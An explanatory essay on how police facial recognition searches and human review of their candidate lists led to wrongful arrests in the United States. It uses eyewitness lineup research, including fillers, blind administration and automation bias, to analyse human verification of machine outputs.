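# Lineup protocols as a model for human verification of AI outputs

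## Facial recognition searches, lineups and what they have in common

Police use an eyewitness lineup to find out whether a witness recognises a suspect. The witness looks at the suspect among several people whom the police know to be innocent, and says which person, if any, committed the crime. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied how to run lineups so that the answer comes from the witness's memory and not from hints about whom the police suspect. A similar problem arises when a person checks a computer's proposed answer, because the person usually knows what the computer proposed. Police facial recognition involves both problems, since software picks out a face and a person then confirms it. Police in the United States have already jailed innocent people on the basis of such confirmations.

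### From a camera image to an investigative lead

A facial recognition search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that is often a frame from a security camera. The officer running the search may have several frames to choose from, and many systems let the officer edit the chosen frame before searching. *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology*, Clare Garvie's 2023 article for the American defence lawyers' association NACDL, describes real investigations in which officers pasted another person's eyes over closed ones and replaced an open mouth and chin with the lower half of a face from the internet. The software cannot distinguish these additions from what the camera recorded.

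The officer then picks a database to search, such as booking photographs or driver's licence pictures. The software converts each face into a template, a set of numbers that a neural network computes from the pixels. It then compares the probe's template with those on file and gives each comparison a similarity score. *Facial Recognition Technology* (National Academies, 2024) contrasts this score with a password, which works only if it is identical to the stored one. No two photographs of a face are identical, so the score is a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide what score is high enough.

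A facial recognition search discards faces that score below a cut-off called the threshold. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with eight faces scoring from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, only the first goes forward. With a threshold of zero, all eight go to a human reviewer in order of score. Criminal investigations generally work the second way. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) describes the threshold in such work as effectively zero, on the understanding that people will go through what may be a long list. This ranked list is called the candidate list, and each face on it is a candidate. The National Physical Laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates in its tests of the software behind Britain's Police National Database, reported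 in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

Police accept long lists because a strict threshold makes the software miss people who are in the database. In the British test, the software searched a database of about 180,000 photographs using 3,513 probe images of people who were in it. With no threshold, it ranked the right face first in 3,510 of those searches. With a threshold of 0.9, it returned the right face first in only 91.9 per cent of them, but it correctly returned nobody in the 3,914 searches for people who were absent. The photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. Security camera stills are often much worse, which lowers accuracy.

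In the last step, an officer or analyst compares the probe image with the candidates and decides which, if any, shows the same person. Most American agencies treat the chosen face as an "investigative lead", meaning something to investigate further. Michigan State Police head their search reports with a warning, in capitals, that the result "is an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest". Probable cause is the degree of suspicion that American law requires for an arrest.

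### Why the list is full of lookalikes

With the threshold at zero, a similarity search returns the most similar faces in the database whether or not the person in the probe image is in it. If that person is absent, Garvie points out, every face on the list is a potential misidentification. A bigger database is more likely to contain the right person, but it also contains more people who look like them. Fingerprint examiners, who search databases in much the same way, call a wrong candidate that closely resembles the right one a close non-match.

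Better software does not remove this problem, although current software is very good. Grother put a 2004 portrait of the speaker into a gallery of 12 million other people. When leading algorithms searched the gallery with a photograph taken ten years later, with the head turned 90 degrees from the camera, they ranked the portrait first with a high score. According to Grother, search now succeeds essentially every time if it uses a recent leading algorithm, the image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality, the stored photograph is not too old, and the database contains a match. A reviewer can judge the image's quality but doesn't know whether the database contains a match.

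The scores give some guidance, since wrong faces tend to score lower. But twins and lookalikes score high, and ageing or a poor photograph lowers the score of a true match, so the two ranges overlap, more for some groups than for others. When the National Physical Laboratory lowered the threshold to 0.8, searches for white subjects who were not in the database returned a face above it 0.04 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 per cent for Black women who were not in the database.

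So the outcome depends heavily on the human reviewer, whose task is hard. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reviews research in which professional facial examiners averaged error rates of around 30 per cent on simulated searches. People can still contribute, because algorithms typically shrink a face to a square of between 112 and 256 pixels a side, which is too coarse to show skin pores. An examiner with two sharp photographs can rule out a candidate on a single mole or scar, though a blurred still from a shop camera seldom shows enough detail for that.

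### Lineups and showups

The simplest way to ask a witness about a suspect is a showup, in which officers present one person, usually near the scene and soon after the crime, and ask whether this is the culprit. Its main advantage is that the witness's memory is fresh. However, seeing only one person may lead the witness to infer that the police think they have the culprit. The US Supreme Court observed in 1967 that the practice had been "widely condemned", as the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) recounts. The equivalent for checking a machine's output is one-to-one review, in which the reviewer sees a single candidate and says whether it is right.

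In a lineup, the suspect appears with fillers, people who cannot have committed the crime, so a witness who picks a filler is clearly mistaken. Most lineups today consist of photographs, usually six in the United States and nine in Britain, with one suspect in each set. Psychologists recommend that the person running the lineup not know which member is the suspect, and that they warn the witness beforehand that the culprit may not be there. The witness may choose nobody.

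That freedom matters because witnesses tend to pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even when the culprit is absent. *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment with 200 witnesses to a staged crime. The experimenters told every witness that the culprit might not be present. Some saw a six-person lineup that included the culprit; 54 per cent picked the culprit and 21 per cent picked nobody. The rest saw the same lineup without the culprit's photograph, which was not replaced. If the 54 per cent had all truly recognised the culprit, about 75 per cent of this second group should have picked nobody, but only 32 per cent did. Most of the choices that had gone to the culprit in the first group went to other faces in the second, and one filler's share rose from 13 to 38 per cent.

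When the culprit is missing from the database, the reviewer of a facial recognition search is in the same position as that second group. The reviewer's task is harder, though, because the software has chosen the remaining faces for their resemblance to the culprit.

### The lineup as an experiment

Psychologists often explain the design of a lineup by comparing it to a scientific experiment, an analogy that Wells and Luus proposed in 1990. The police hypothesize that the suspect is the culprit. They assemble materials (the photographs), choose a design (where the suspect's picture goes), instruct a subject (the witness), run the procedure and record the result. Then they ask whether the result should change their minds. Laboratory precautions also apply to lineups. An experimenter who knows which patients received the real drug can unintentionally influence the outcome, and so can an officer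 who knows which photograph is the suspect's.

Fillers serve as a lineup's control condition. Suppose a hundred witnesses remember nothing useful but feel obliged to choose someone, and the suspect is innocent and no more conspicuous than anyone else in a lineup of six. About 17 witnesses will pick the suspect. The other 83 will pick a filler, which the police can see is an error. In showups, all hundred would identify the suspect, and nothing in the record would distinguish them from witnesses who really remembered. Fillers divert most guesses away from the suspect and reveal them as guesses, but they don't improve anyone's memory.

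Wells and colleagues concede that the analogy has limits. An experimenter can recruit more subjects until chance is an unlikely explanation, but a crime may have only one witness, who could pick the suspect by luck. Even then, the police can add a control by first showing the witness a blank lineup, containing only fillers. In an experiment, witnesses who correctly rejected a blank lineup were far less likely to make a false identification in the real lineup that followed.

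### A test with no wrong answer

A candidate list has no fillers, so its resemblance to a lineup is misleading. Both show a person a row of similar faces from which to pick one or none, which is why Garvie compares the reviewing officer to an eyewitness. But every face on a candidate list belongs to someone the police might investigate, so any choice incriminates someone. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, liken a lineup containing only suspects to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer", and Stewart and Kukucka apply the comparison to facial recognition. The name a reviewer submits therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer was careful.

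Police have run all-suspect lineups with human witnesses, sometimes with terrible results. In the 1980s Jennifer Thompson, who had been raped, looked at a set of photographs, all of suspects. She hesitated for nearly five minutes before choosing Ronald Cotton and saying "I think this is the guy". She became more certain after the police encouraged her, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. The real attacker was not in the set. Fillers might not have changed the outcome, but a witness that unsure would have had a good chance of choosing one, and the police would have known she was wrong.

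A witness works from memory, often of a few frightening seconds, while a reviewer can study both pictures on the screen at leisure. This difference matters less here than it seems to, because fillers expose guessing whatever its cause, and people are poor at matching photographs of strangers even when they don't have to rely on memory.

Similarity also causes problems when police put the suspect in a lineup. A suspect found through a surveillance image will resemble the culprit whether guilty or not. Wixted and Wells conclude that the fillers in such a lineup need to resemble the image as well. They cite the case of Michael McAlister, who came under suspicion because he looked like a composite sketch made with the victim's help. The victim then identified him, and he spent 29 years in prison for another man's crime.

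### Two biases, and how to count a reviewer's errors

Fillers deal with guessing, but a reviewer may also favour a candidate because of case information that should have no bearing on the judgement. This is called contextual bias. In a 2006 study by Dror and Charlton, which Stewart and Kukucka describe, fingerprint examiners looked again at pairs of prints they had judged before, this time believing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements.

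Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's output, including accepting its errors. In 2012, Dror and other colleagues tested for it by shuffling candidate lists from a fingerprint database search before examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. The examiners in both studies were professionals, so inexperience does little to explain the results.

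A reviewer who accepts a right candidate scores a hit, one who accepts a wrong candidate makes a false alarm, and one who rejects a right candidate makes a miss. Anyone relying on the reviewer needs to know how likely a given decision is to be right. For acceptances, this is the positive predictive value, the share of acceptances that are right. For rejections, it is the negative predictive value, the share of rejections that are right. Both depend on how often the candidates themselves are right. The table shows results for an imaginary reviewer who checks 1,000 candidates one at a time and errs on 30 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

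| Right candidates among the 1,000 | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 | 70% | 70% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 270 | 630 | 21% | 95% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows. Seven in ten acceptances are correct when half the candidates are right, but only about one in five is correct when one candidate in ten is right. Police rarely know which row applies to them, because they rarely know how often the person they want is in the database.

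By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who does no checking can appear to do excellent work. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, someone who approves every candidate unread will have a positive predictive value of 95 per cent and catch none of the errors. To distinguish this from real checking, a tester has to give the reviewer answers that the tester knows are wrong, without saying so. The practical problem is how to ask a person to check an answer without revealing which answer you expect.

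## Where the human check failed in the wrongful arrests

In each of the eight cases described here, at least one person wrongly accepted the software's candidate before police made the arrest, and in most cases two or three people did. They made their mistakes at different points, so a remedy for one kind of mistake may do nothing to prevent another.

The evidence is also better for some cases than for others. Two of the fullest accounts are court complaints that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed on behalf of the people arrested, the *First Amended Complaint* (2023) for Robert Williams and the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) for Robert Dillon. A complaint gives only one side's account, and no trial has tested either of these. Most of the details below about Angela Lipps and Alain Vizcay Osorio are also allegations from their lawsuits. The evidence is stronger in Christopher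 Gatlin's case because a body camera recorded the lineup and a judge ruled on it, as the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports. Inquest's *Tech Won't Fix Eyewitness Identification*, an essay in a magazine critical of mass incarceration, recounts the arrests of Nijeer Parks, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff.

| Person, police force and date of arrest | Crime | Who accepted the candidate | What followed |
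|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, Woodbridge, New Jersey, February 2019 | Shoplifting, assault while fleeing police | The detective; an officer who had seen the thief | Ten days in jail; case dismissed |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, July 2019 | Breaking a teacher's phone | The teacher, at a lineup | Three days in custody; charges dropped |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, January 2020 | Theft of watches | A state image examiner; a security consultant, at a lineup | About 30 hours in jail; charges dropped |
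| Christopher Gatlin, St Louis, August 2021 | Assault on a security guard | The detective; the injured guard, at a lineup | 16 months in jail; charges dropped in 2024 |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, February 2023 | Carjacking | The driver, at a lineup | 11 hours in custody; case dismissed |
| Robert Dillon, Jacksonville Beach, Florida, August 2024 | Trying to lure a child | The detective; a restaurant manager, at a lineup | A night in jail; charges dropped |
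| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Florence, Kentucky, 2024 | Cheque fraud | The detective | Jail; charges dropped in 2025 |
| Angela Lipps, Fargo, North Dakota, July 2025 | Bank fraud | The detective | In jail until 24 December 2025 |

### Choosing from the candidate list

Detroit police were investigating the theft of watches from a Shinola shop in October 2018. The footage was dark, and a hat hid part of the thief's face. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner working for the state of Michigan, went through hundreds of photographs that the software had returned and chose Robert Williams. Lawyers questioned Coulson under oath in 2023, and the Washington Post quotes the explanation: "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips". Coulson also mentioned his cheeks and the whites of his eyes. These are all similarities, and the software had already selected the photographs for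 their similarity to the thief. An examiner needed to find differences to tell Williams from the thief, and very few are visible in a dark still.

Williams alleges that the search matched the photograph on his expired driver's licence but not the one on his current licence. An examiner who knew this might have asked why the software matched only one of the two photographs.

The person who picks from the list also decides how much of it the next person sees. In Dillon's case, Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search for the smaller police force at Jacksonville Beach. Scott O'Connell, the detective there, wrote in his notes that Walters had reported "a 93% match on facial features". Dillon alleges that Walters left out the number of candidates, their scores and any warning that the result was only a lead. A similarity score of 93 does not mean a 93 per cent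 chance that the two faces belong to one person, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether the next face scored 60 or 92. According to the ACLU, the probe image was probably an officer's phone photo of a computer screen showing the footage.

Ryan Kilmer, the detective in Osorio's case, apparently had a short list and still chose the wrong man. A man had tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, in August 2024, and Kilmer searched with a still from the bank's camera. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (the newsletter Uniting Now, 2026) reports from the lawsuit that the software returned two people: Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, in an old booking photograph, and a man with another name, on Facebook. At most one of them could be the suspect. Kilmer chose Osorio, and the lawsuit doesn't explain why.

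### The detective's own comparison

Nobody but Kilmer seems to have checked the match before Osorio's arrest. The lawsuit alleges that the two men differed in haircut, head shape and facial features, and had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

The Lipps case also depended on a detective's judgement. In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Facial recognition identified her as Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, and US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint. In September 2026 Lipps sued the city of Fargo and its detective, Lucas Heck. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* summarises the allegations that Heck knew Lipps lived in Tennessee and had never been to North Dakota, and that she did not fit the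 description of the woman on the footage. Police in neighbouring West Fargo allegedly thought the search result was too weak to support charges. Lipps's lawyer eventually produced bank records that placed her more than 1,200 miles away.

Lipps also alleges that the search used the photograph on the fake card, not the surveillance footage. A forger can put anyone's picture on a card, and if this one did not show the thief, even a perfect match would have led to the wrong woman. In a similar case in Miami in 2024, the software correctly recognised Jason Vernau in a bank's video, but the bank's investigator had sent police a clip of the wrong customer. Vernau had been cashing a legitimate cheque, and even a careful comparison of faces would not have revealed the mistake.

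Police in the Parks case also began with the photograph on a fake identity card, which a shoplifter had handed to officers at a hotel before escaping in a car. The detective decided it matched Parks's driver's licence, then showed Parks's photograph to an officer who had seen the man. The officer thought Parks was the man. This was a showup, and the officer could easily infer why he was looking at the picture. Parks had a receipt that placed him 30 miles away. According to documents that the Washington Post obtained, DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody else, though the ACLU says police made the arrest without waiting for those results.

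The fact that a name came from facial recognition can also get lost as the name is passed on. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by the ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler, describes how a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to a national email list. A subscriber ran a search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives compared the photographs, thought the women looked alike, and obtained warrants. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

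The local prosecutor in Florence, Louis Kelly, defends this sort of judgement, telling the Post that officers must be free to "use common sense and available methods". But common sense is not much help with unfamiliar faces. In *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, the psychologist Fitzgerald (2026) cites a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues in which novices made errors on 19 per cent of face comparisons. The error rate was 10 per cent for professional reviewers who compared more than 50 faces a day and 24 per cent for those who compared ten or fewer. A detective who runs an occasional search probably has more in common with the last group, or with the novices.

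### The witness lineup

Police held a lineup in five of the eight cases, and all five lineups ended with the witness choosing the software's candidate.

The Shinola security consultant who picked out Williams had not seen the theft. By Williams's account, the consultant was not in the shop that day and had only watched the same video that the police had. Fitzgerald also describes the consultant as someone who never witnessed the crime. Detroit officers had told the consultant that facial recognition produced their lead. During the lineup, the consultant held a still from the video against the six photographs while the case detective, Donald Bussa, stood a few feet away. With no memory to test, the lineup became another comparison between a poor image and a lookalike, made by someone who knew that a computer had already found a match.

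The other four witnesses had at least seen the person they were asked to identify. Michael Oliver's accuser, a teacher, was filming a fight outside a school when someone snatched the phone and threw it down. The teacher first named a former student called Terry. After the search pointed to Oliver, police dropped that lead without interviewing any students, and the teacher then chose Oliver from a lineup. Oliver had tattoos on his arms and above his left eyebrow, and the culprit had none. Prosecutors insisted for months that he could have got them in the weeks between the incident and his arrest.

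Porcha Woodruff's case is harder to blame on a poor witness. The victim had picked up a woman in his car and taken her to a liquor store and a petrol station before someone robbed him at gunpoint. Police ran a search on a woman who later returned his phone, and the victim identified Woodruff from six photographs as his passenger. He had spent far longer with the passenger than most witnesses spend with a culprit, but he still chose the wrong face. Police arrested Woodruff two weeks after the carjacking, when she was eight months pregnant, which the passenger was not. A photograph of a face doesn't show pregnancy, tattooed arms, height or weight. Trevis Williams, who was arrested in New York in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

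In Gatlin's case the witness, Michael Feldman, at first chose someone else. Feldman was a security guard whom two men had beaten on a railway platform near St Louis. The search used a blurry picture of an attacker in a hood and a surgical mask. Feldman had suffered a brain injury and told the officers that he remembered very little. He went through six photographs, put Gatlin's on the discard pile and pointed to another man, saying "I want to say it's him". The officers did not accept this choice, which was a sign that he was guessing. After Feldman wavered, a detective asked him to think about the attacker's complexion and to picture Gatlin and the other man in a stocking cap. Feldman picked Gatlin and looked up at the detective, who said "Okay!" and told him to sign the photograph.

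A third officer was there to run the lineup impartially, but Judge Brian May found that the detective had interfered and hinted at which photograph showed the suspect. The judge ruled in February 2024 that the identification could not be used in court. Nothing else tied Gatlin to the crime, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

In Dillon's case, a man had twice asked a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him. The restaurant's manager, busy with other work, had not seen or heard the whole exchange, but she had seen the man and said he was a regular customer. Police never showed the girl any photographs. Two months later the manager looked at six and wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's. Her familiarity with the man made her identification sound strong. But Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and was unlikely to be a regular, so her claim that the man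 was one should have counted against Dillon's guilt.

### What went into the warrant

In the United States, a judge or magistrate approves an arrest warrant based on a sworn statement from the police. The magistrate is the last person who can stop a mistaken arrest but knows the least about the case, because the officer decides what goes into the statement.

Dillon alleges that O'Connell knew of evidence that he left out of the warrant application. Police licence-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. Dillon had told O'Connell by phone that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell replied that he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was "convinced it was you". The application did not mention the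 camera records, the call, or that the manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. It did say that the manager had picked the same man whom Walters had identified with facial recognition, as if the two findings were separate.

Williams makes similar allegations against Bussa, who asked for a warrant right after the lineup. Bussa's request left out that the consultant had only seen a video and already knew about the search. It also left out that Bussa linked the thief to thefts from other shops, where police had a licence plate with no connection to Williams. In many cases the Post reviewed, police wrote in their paperwork only that the suspect "has been identified", without explaining how.

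On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled on a detective's responsibility for such gaps. He refused Kilmer's request to dismiss Osorio's suit, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that a person has committed a crime, according to Reuters, which ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that Osorio's warrant would have failed if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion. For now, the judge also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law.

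The decision lets the case go forward but does not settle what Kilmer did. It also does not obviously help people like Dillon or Woodruff, because Osorio's detective allegedly had only a match, while their detectives could say that a witness had corroborated it. In a brief supporting Woodruff's lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argues that a witness identification resting solely on a search result is "inherently suggestive" and too unreliable to justify an arrest.

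### Fifteen known cases, and no total

The newest count of publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed an incorrect search result is 15, from the complaint the ACLU filed for Dillon in July 2026. According to the complaint, in more than half of these cases a witness chose the software's candidate from a lineup.

Published counts differ because they stop at different dates and include different kinds of cases. In April 2026 Yu and Wessler listed 14 people by name. Two months later, the public learned that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had jailed Jalil Richardson for nearly three months over a car theft. The Post had counted eight people in January 2025, including Vernau, whom the ACLU leaves off its list, presumably because the software had matched him correctly. Neither ACLU document names Osorio. Fifteen is therefore best read as a minimum, especially for recent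 years, since cases can take a long time to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and nobody reported it publicly until April 2026.

Other mistakes may never surface. Francisco Arteaga, accused of robbing a phone repair shop in New Jersey, had an alibi and won an appeal for information about the search that led to him. After almost four years in jail awaiting trial, he pleaded guilty. He may have been guilty, but no count of wrongful arrests would include an innocent person who pleaded guilty in his position.

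The Post's reporters tried to find out how often police skip the corroboration that their own rules require. They identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 of those departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had corroborated the match. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

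Fifteen of 23 departments is a high proportion, but a single uncorroborated arrest was enough for a department to be counted. Departments that keep detailed records and agree to share them may also differ from the rest. And an arrest without corroboration is not necessarily an arrest of the wrong person. The Post's article reports four uncorroborated arrests by the Florence police, the department of the detective Osorio is suing. One of the four people arrested pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open.

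Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases. Clearview AI, which sells the software, told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police, but not every search leads to an arrest, and most police departments don't have to report their use of the technology. A list of wrongful arrests also leaves out the searches that led to the right person. Some of those probably involved the same shortcuts, with an officer who glanced at two photographs and happened to be right. The cases show some of the ways a human check can fail, and that more than one kind of witness can fail it, but not how often it fails or whether police who use facial recognition arrest more innocent people than police who don't.

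Detroit may eventually supply a total for one city. Its settlement with Williams required the police department to review every facial recognition search between February 2017 and August 2023 that produced a lead followed by an arrest or a warrant, and to record whether there had been independent evidence.

### Why a witness tends to agree with the software

Poor procedure partly explains why the lineups failed, most plainly in Gatlin's case. But even a perfectly run lineup would only weakly confirm a facial recognition match, because the witness and the software respond to the same resemblance. If the software wrongly picks someone who looks like the culprit, the witness is likely to pick him too. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who has studied lineups for decades, told the Post.

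Fitzgerald contrasts this with a famous fingerprint error. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, American investigators matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud. Because Mayfield became a suspect because of a fingerprint, there was no reason for his face to look like Daoud's. A witness who had seen Daoud would have had a fair chance of noticing that Mayfield was the wrong man. The same is true of a suspect whom police find by following a tracking dog to a house.

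More witnesses do not solve the problem if they all respond to the same face. Thomas Haynesworth was innocent, but a rape victim who saw him in the street accused him, and four other victims then picked him out of police lineups. Each of the five women may have been reacting to how closely he resembled the real attacker, so their identifications may not have been separate pieces of evidence, though they would look overwhelming if counted that way.

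As a made-up example, suppose police run 1,000 lineups with one suspect in each, and 300 of the suspects are guilty. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 65 per cent of the time. They might pick an innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time if the suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, but 40 per cent of the time if the suspect is a lookalike that a search engine found.

| Innocent suspects are | Guilty suspects picked (of 300) | Innocent suspects picked (of 700) | Chance that a picked suspect is guilty |
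|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, picked 10% of the time | 195 | 70 | 74% |
| Lookalikes, picked 40% of the time | 195 | 280 | 41% |

With ordinary suspects, a pick raises the chance of guilt from 30 per cent to about 74 per cent. With lookalikes, a pick raises it only to about 41 per cent, so most of the people picked are innocent. The witnesses in both rows are equally good at recognising guilty suspects and may be equally confident. A detective who applies the first row's figure to lookalikes will badly overrate the evidence.

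Now suppose that the detective first checks something unrelated to faces, such as whether the suspect's phone was near the scene, and that the check is positive for 80 per cent of guilty suspects and 5 per cent of innocent ones. That leaves 240 guilty suspects and 35 innocent ones, so the chance of guilt is 87 per cent before any witness looks at a photograph. A pick from a lineup then raises it to 92 per cent, even if the 35 are lookalikes, but the phone records account for nearly all of the total increase.

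The order of the two steps doesn't change the final figure, but it matters because police tend to stop investigating after a witness picks someone, as they did in several of these cases. Checking the phone first also keeps 665 innocent people out of the lineups, and witnesses would have picked 266 of them.

### Evidence before the lineup

Police agencies and their suppliers generally answer such criticism by saying that a match is only a lead. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's facial recognition system, told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that results "are never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. The office argued that if an officer arrested Dillon just because his photograph came up in a search, the fault lies solely with that officer.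 *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, draws the same conclusion from the Post's findings, arguing that the software finds people who look like the suspect, as it should, and police then misuse the result.

The warning that a match is only an investigative lead describes the software fairly, but it had already failed as a safeguard. Jacksonville Beach had a written policy that results were "strictly investigative leads". St Louis had told its officers not to rely on a result as the sole basis for any decision, and Florence had a similar rule. Detroit's policy of September 2019 called for "further investigation", and its officers arrested Woodruff three and a half years later. The ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* identifies the weak point in such policies, which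 is that a lineup counts as further investigation. An officer who gets a match and shows it to a witness can believe that he or she has followed the policy. After Woodruff's arrest became public, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a search to a lineup could "taint the photo lineup".

A more specific rule is that police should have evidence against a person, apart from appearance, before showing that person's face to a witness. Psychologists call this evidence-based suspicion. Detroit adopted a version of the rule in June 2024 as part of a settlement with Williams, and paid him $300,000 without admitting liability. The policy is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Before a photographic lineup, a supervisor must make sure that there is "an independent basis supported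 by reliable evidence" that the suspect committed the crime, and a facial recognition lead does not count as one. An arrest or a warrant request requires "additional independent reliable evidence" beyond the lead and a lineup identification.

Other clauses address particular failures in the Williams case. Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup, a rule that would have excluded the security consultant. Officers may not tell the witness about the facial recognition search, and whoever runs the lineup must not know which photograph shows the suspect. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve the choice of candidate, but the rules do not require the second examiner to judge without knowing the first one's answer. The report on the search must state the flaws in the probe image, any edits made to it, and the dates of any other photographs of the candidate in the database.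 Police must attach that report to any warrant request for the person it names. They may use facial recognition only for serious violent crimes and certain home break-ins, so a theft of watches would no longer qualify. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

The clause barring the lineup from including the image that the search returned probably protects suspects less than it appears to. Bussa had put Williams's current licence photograph in the lineup, not the expired one that the software matched, and the consultant still picked him. A different photograph of a lookalike will still resemble the culprit, so most of the protection comes from requiring independent evidence.

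As of July 2026, according to the complaint in Dillon's case, only Detroit and the state of Indiana specifically prohibited arrests based solely on a search result and a photo lineup. At least 20 jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, had banned police from using facial recognition altogether. In New Jersey, where police arrested Parks, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidance for examiners, has published a draft advising investigators not to rely on an eyewitness alone to corroborate a lead.

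A ban on arrests still allows police to hold the lineup first and look for other evidence afterwards, when they may already have a witness who is certain. Detroit's rule applies earlier. In Jacksonville Beach, by Dillon's account, O'Connell requested the licence-plate records on 9 January 2024. The manager viewed the lineup on the 10th, and on the 12th the analyst ran the search, which found no trace of Dillon's vehicles.

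## How far the machine's answer sways the reviewer

It is hard to know why the reviewers in the wrongful arrests accepted the wrong face. The examiner who picked Robert Williams may have trusted the software, or may have compared a dark still with a man who looked like the thief. Hiding the software's answer should help if that answer swayed the reviewer, but will do little if the faces were too alike. Experiments can separate these explanations, because a researcher can attach a supposed machine answer to a face at random or show the face with no answer.

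### Random scores and random criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka came closest to imitating a police search in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They recruited 149 American adults online to act as facial examiners in two searches. In each search, participants saw a surveillance picture from a real investigation next to three candidates that software had supposedly returned. The researchers had found the candidates with Google's reverse image search, and all were presumably innocent. Participants rated each candidate's resemblance to the person in the surveillance picture from 1 to 7, then chose one candidate or "none of them".

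To test automation bias in one search, the researchers randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84 to the candidates, three white men. The scores changed how alike the faces seemed. Whichever man had the 98 received an average similarity rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 for the 90 and 3.20 for the 84. But the scores did not change whom people chose. Of the 110 participants who picked somebody, 34.5 per cent picked the man with the highest score, 31.8 per cent the middle and 33.6 per cent the lowest, which is about what chance would produce.

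The other search tested contextual bias, using three Black men, each randomly assigned a line of biography. One was described as having convictions for similar crimes, one as already in prison when the robbery happened, and one as a US Coast Guard veteran. The ratings differed less this time (3.53, 3.22 and 3.14), but the choices differed a lot. Of the 84 participants who picked somebody, 51.2 per cent picked the man with the criminal record, 26.2 per cent the prisoner and 22.6 per cent the veteran. The prisoner had a perfect alibi, but Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed he had been in prison and missed the dates.

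The experiment doesn't establish that a story sways people more than a number does, because the number always came with white faces and the story with Black ones. Most participants (69 per cent) were white, and people find it harder to identify faces of another race. Difficult judgements are more open to bias, so the difference in results could be due to race, to the type of information or to both. Many participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, and people who barely noticed a score can't have been much influenced by it. None of the participants was a professional examiner. Because no search contained the right person, the experiment can't show whether scores and biographies also make reviewers miss true matches.

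The most worrying result is that most participants accused somebody even though every candidate was wrong. About 74 per cent did so in the search with scores, and 57 per cent in the search with biographies. This has little to do with either kind of bias. Hiding the criminal record would probably have spread the accusations more evenly among three innocent men, but it is unknown whether it would have reduced them, because no group made its choices without the extra information.

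### The top of a fingerprint list

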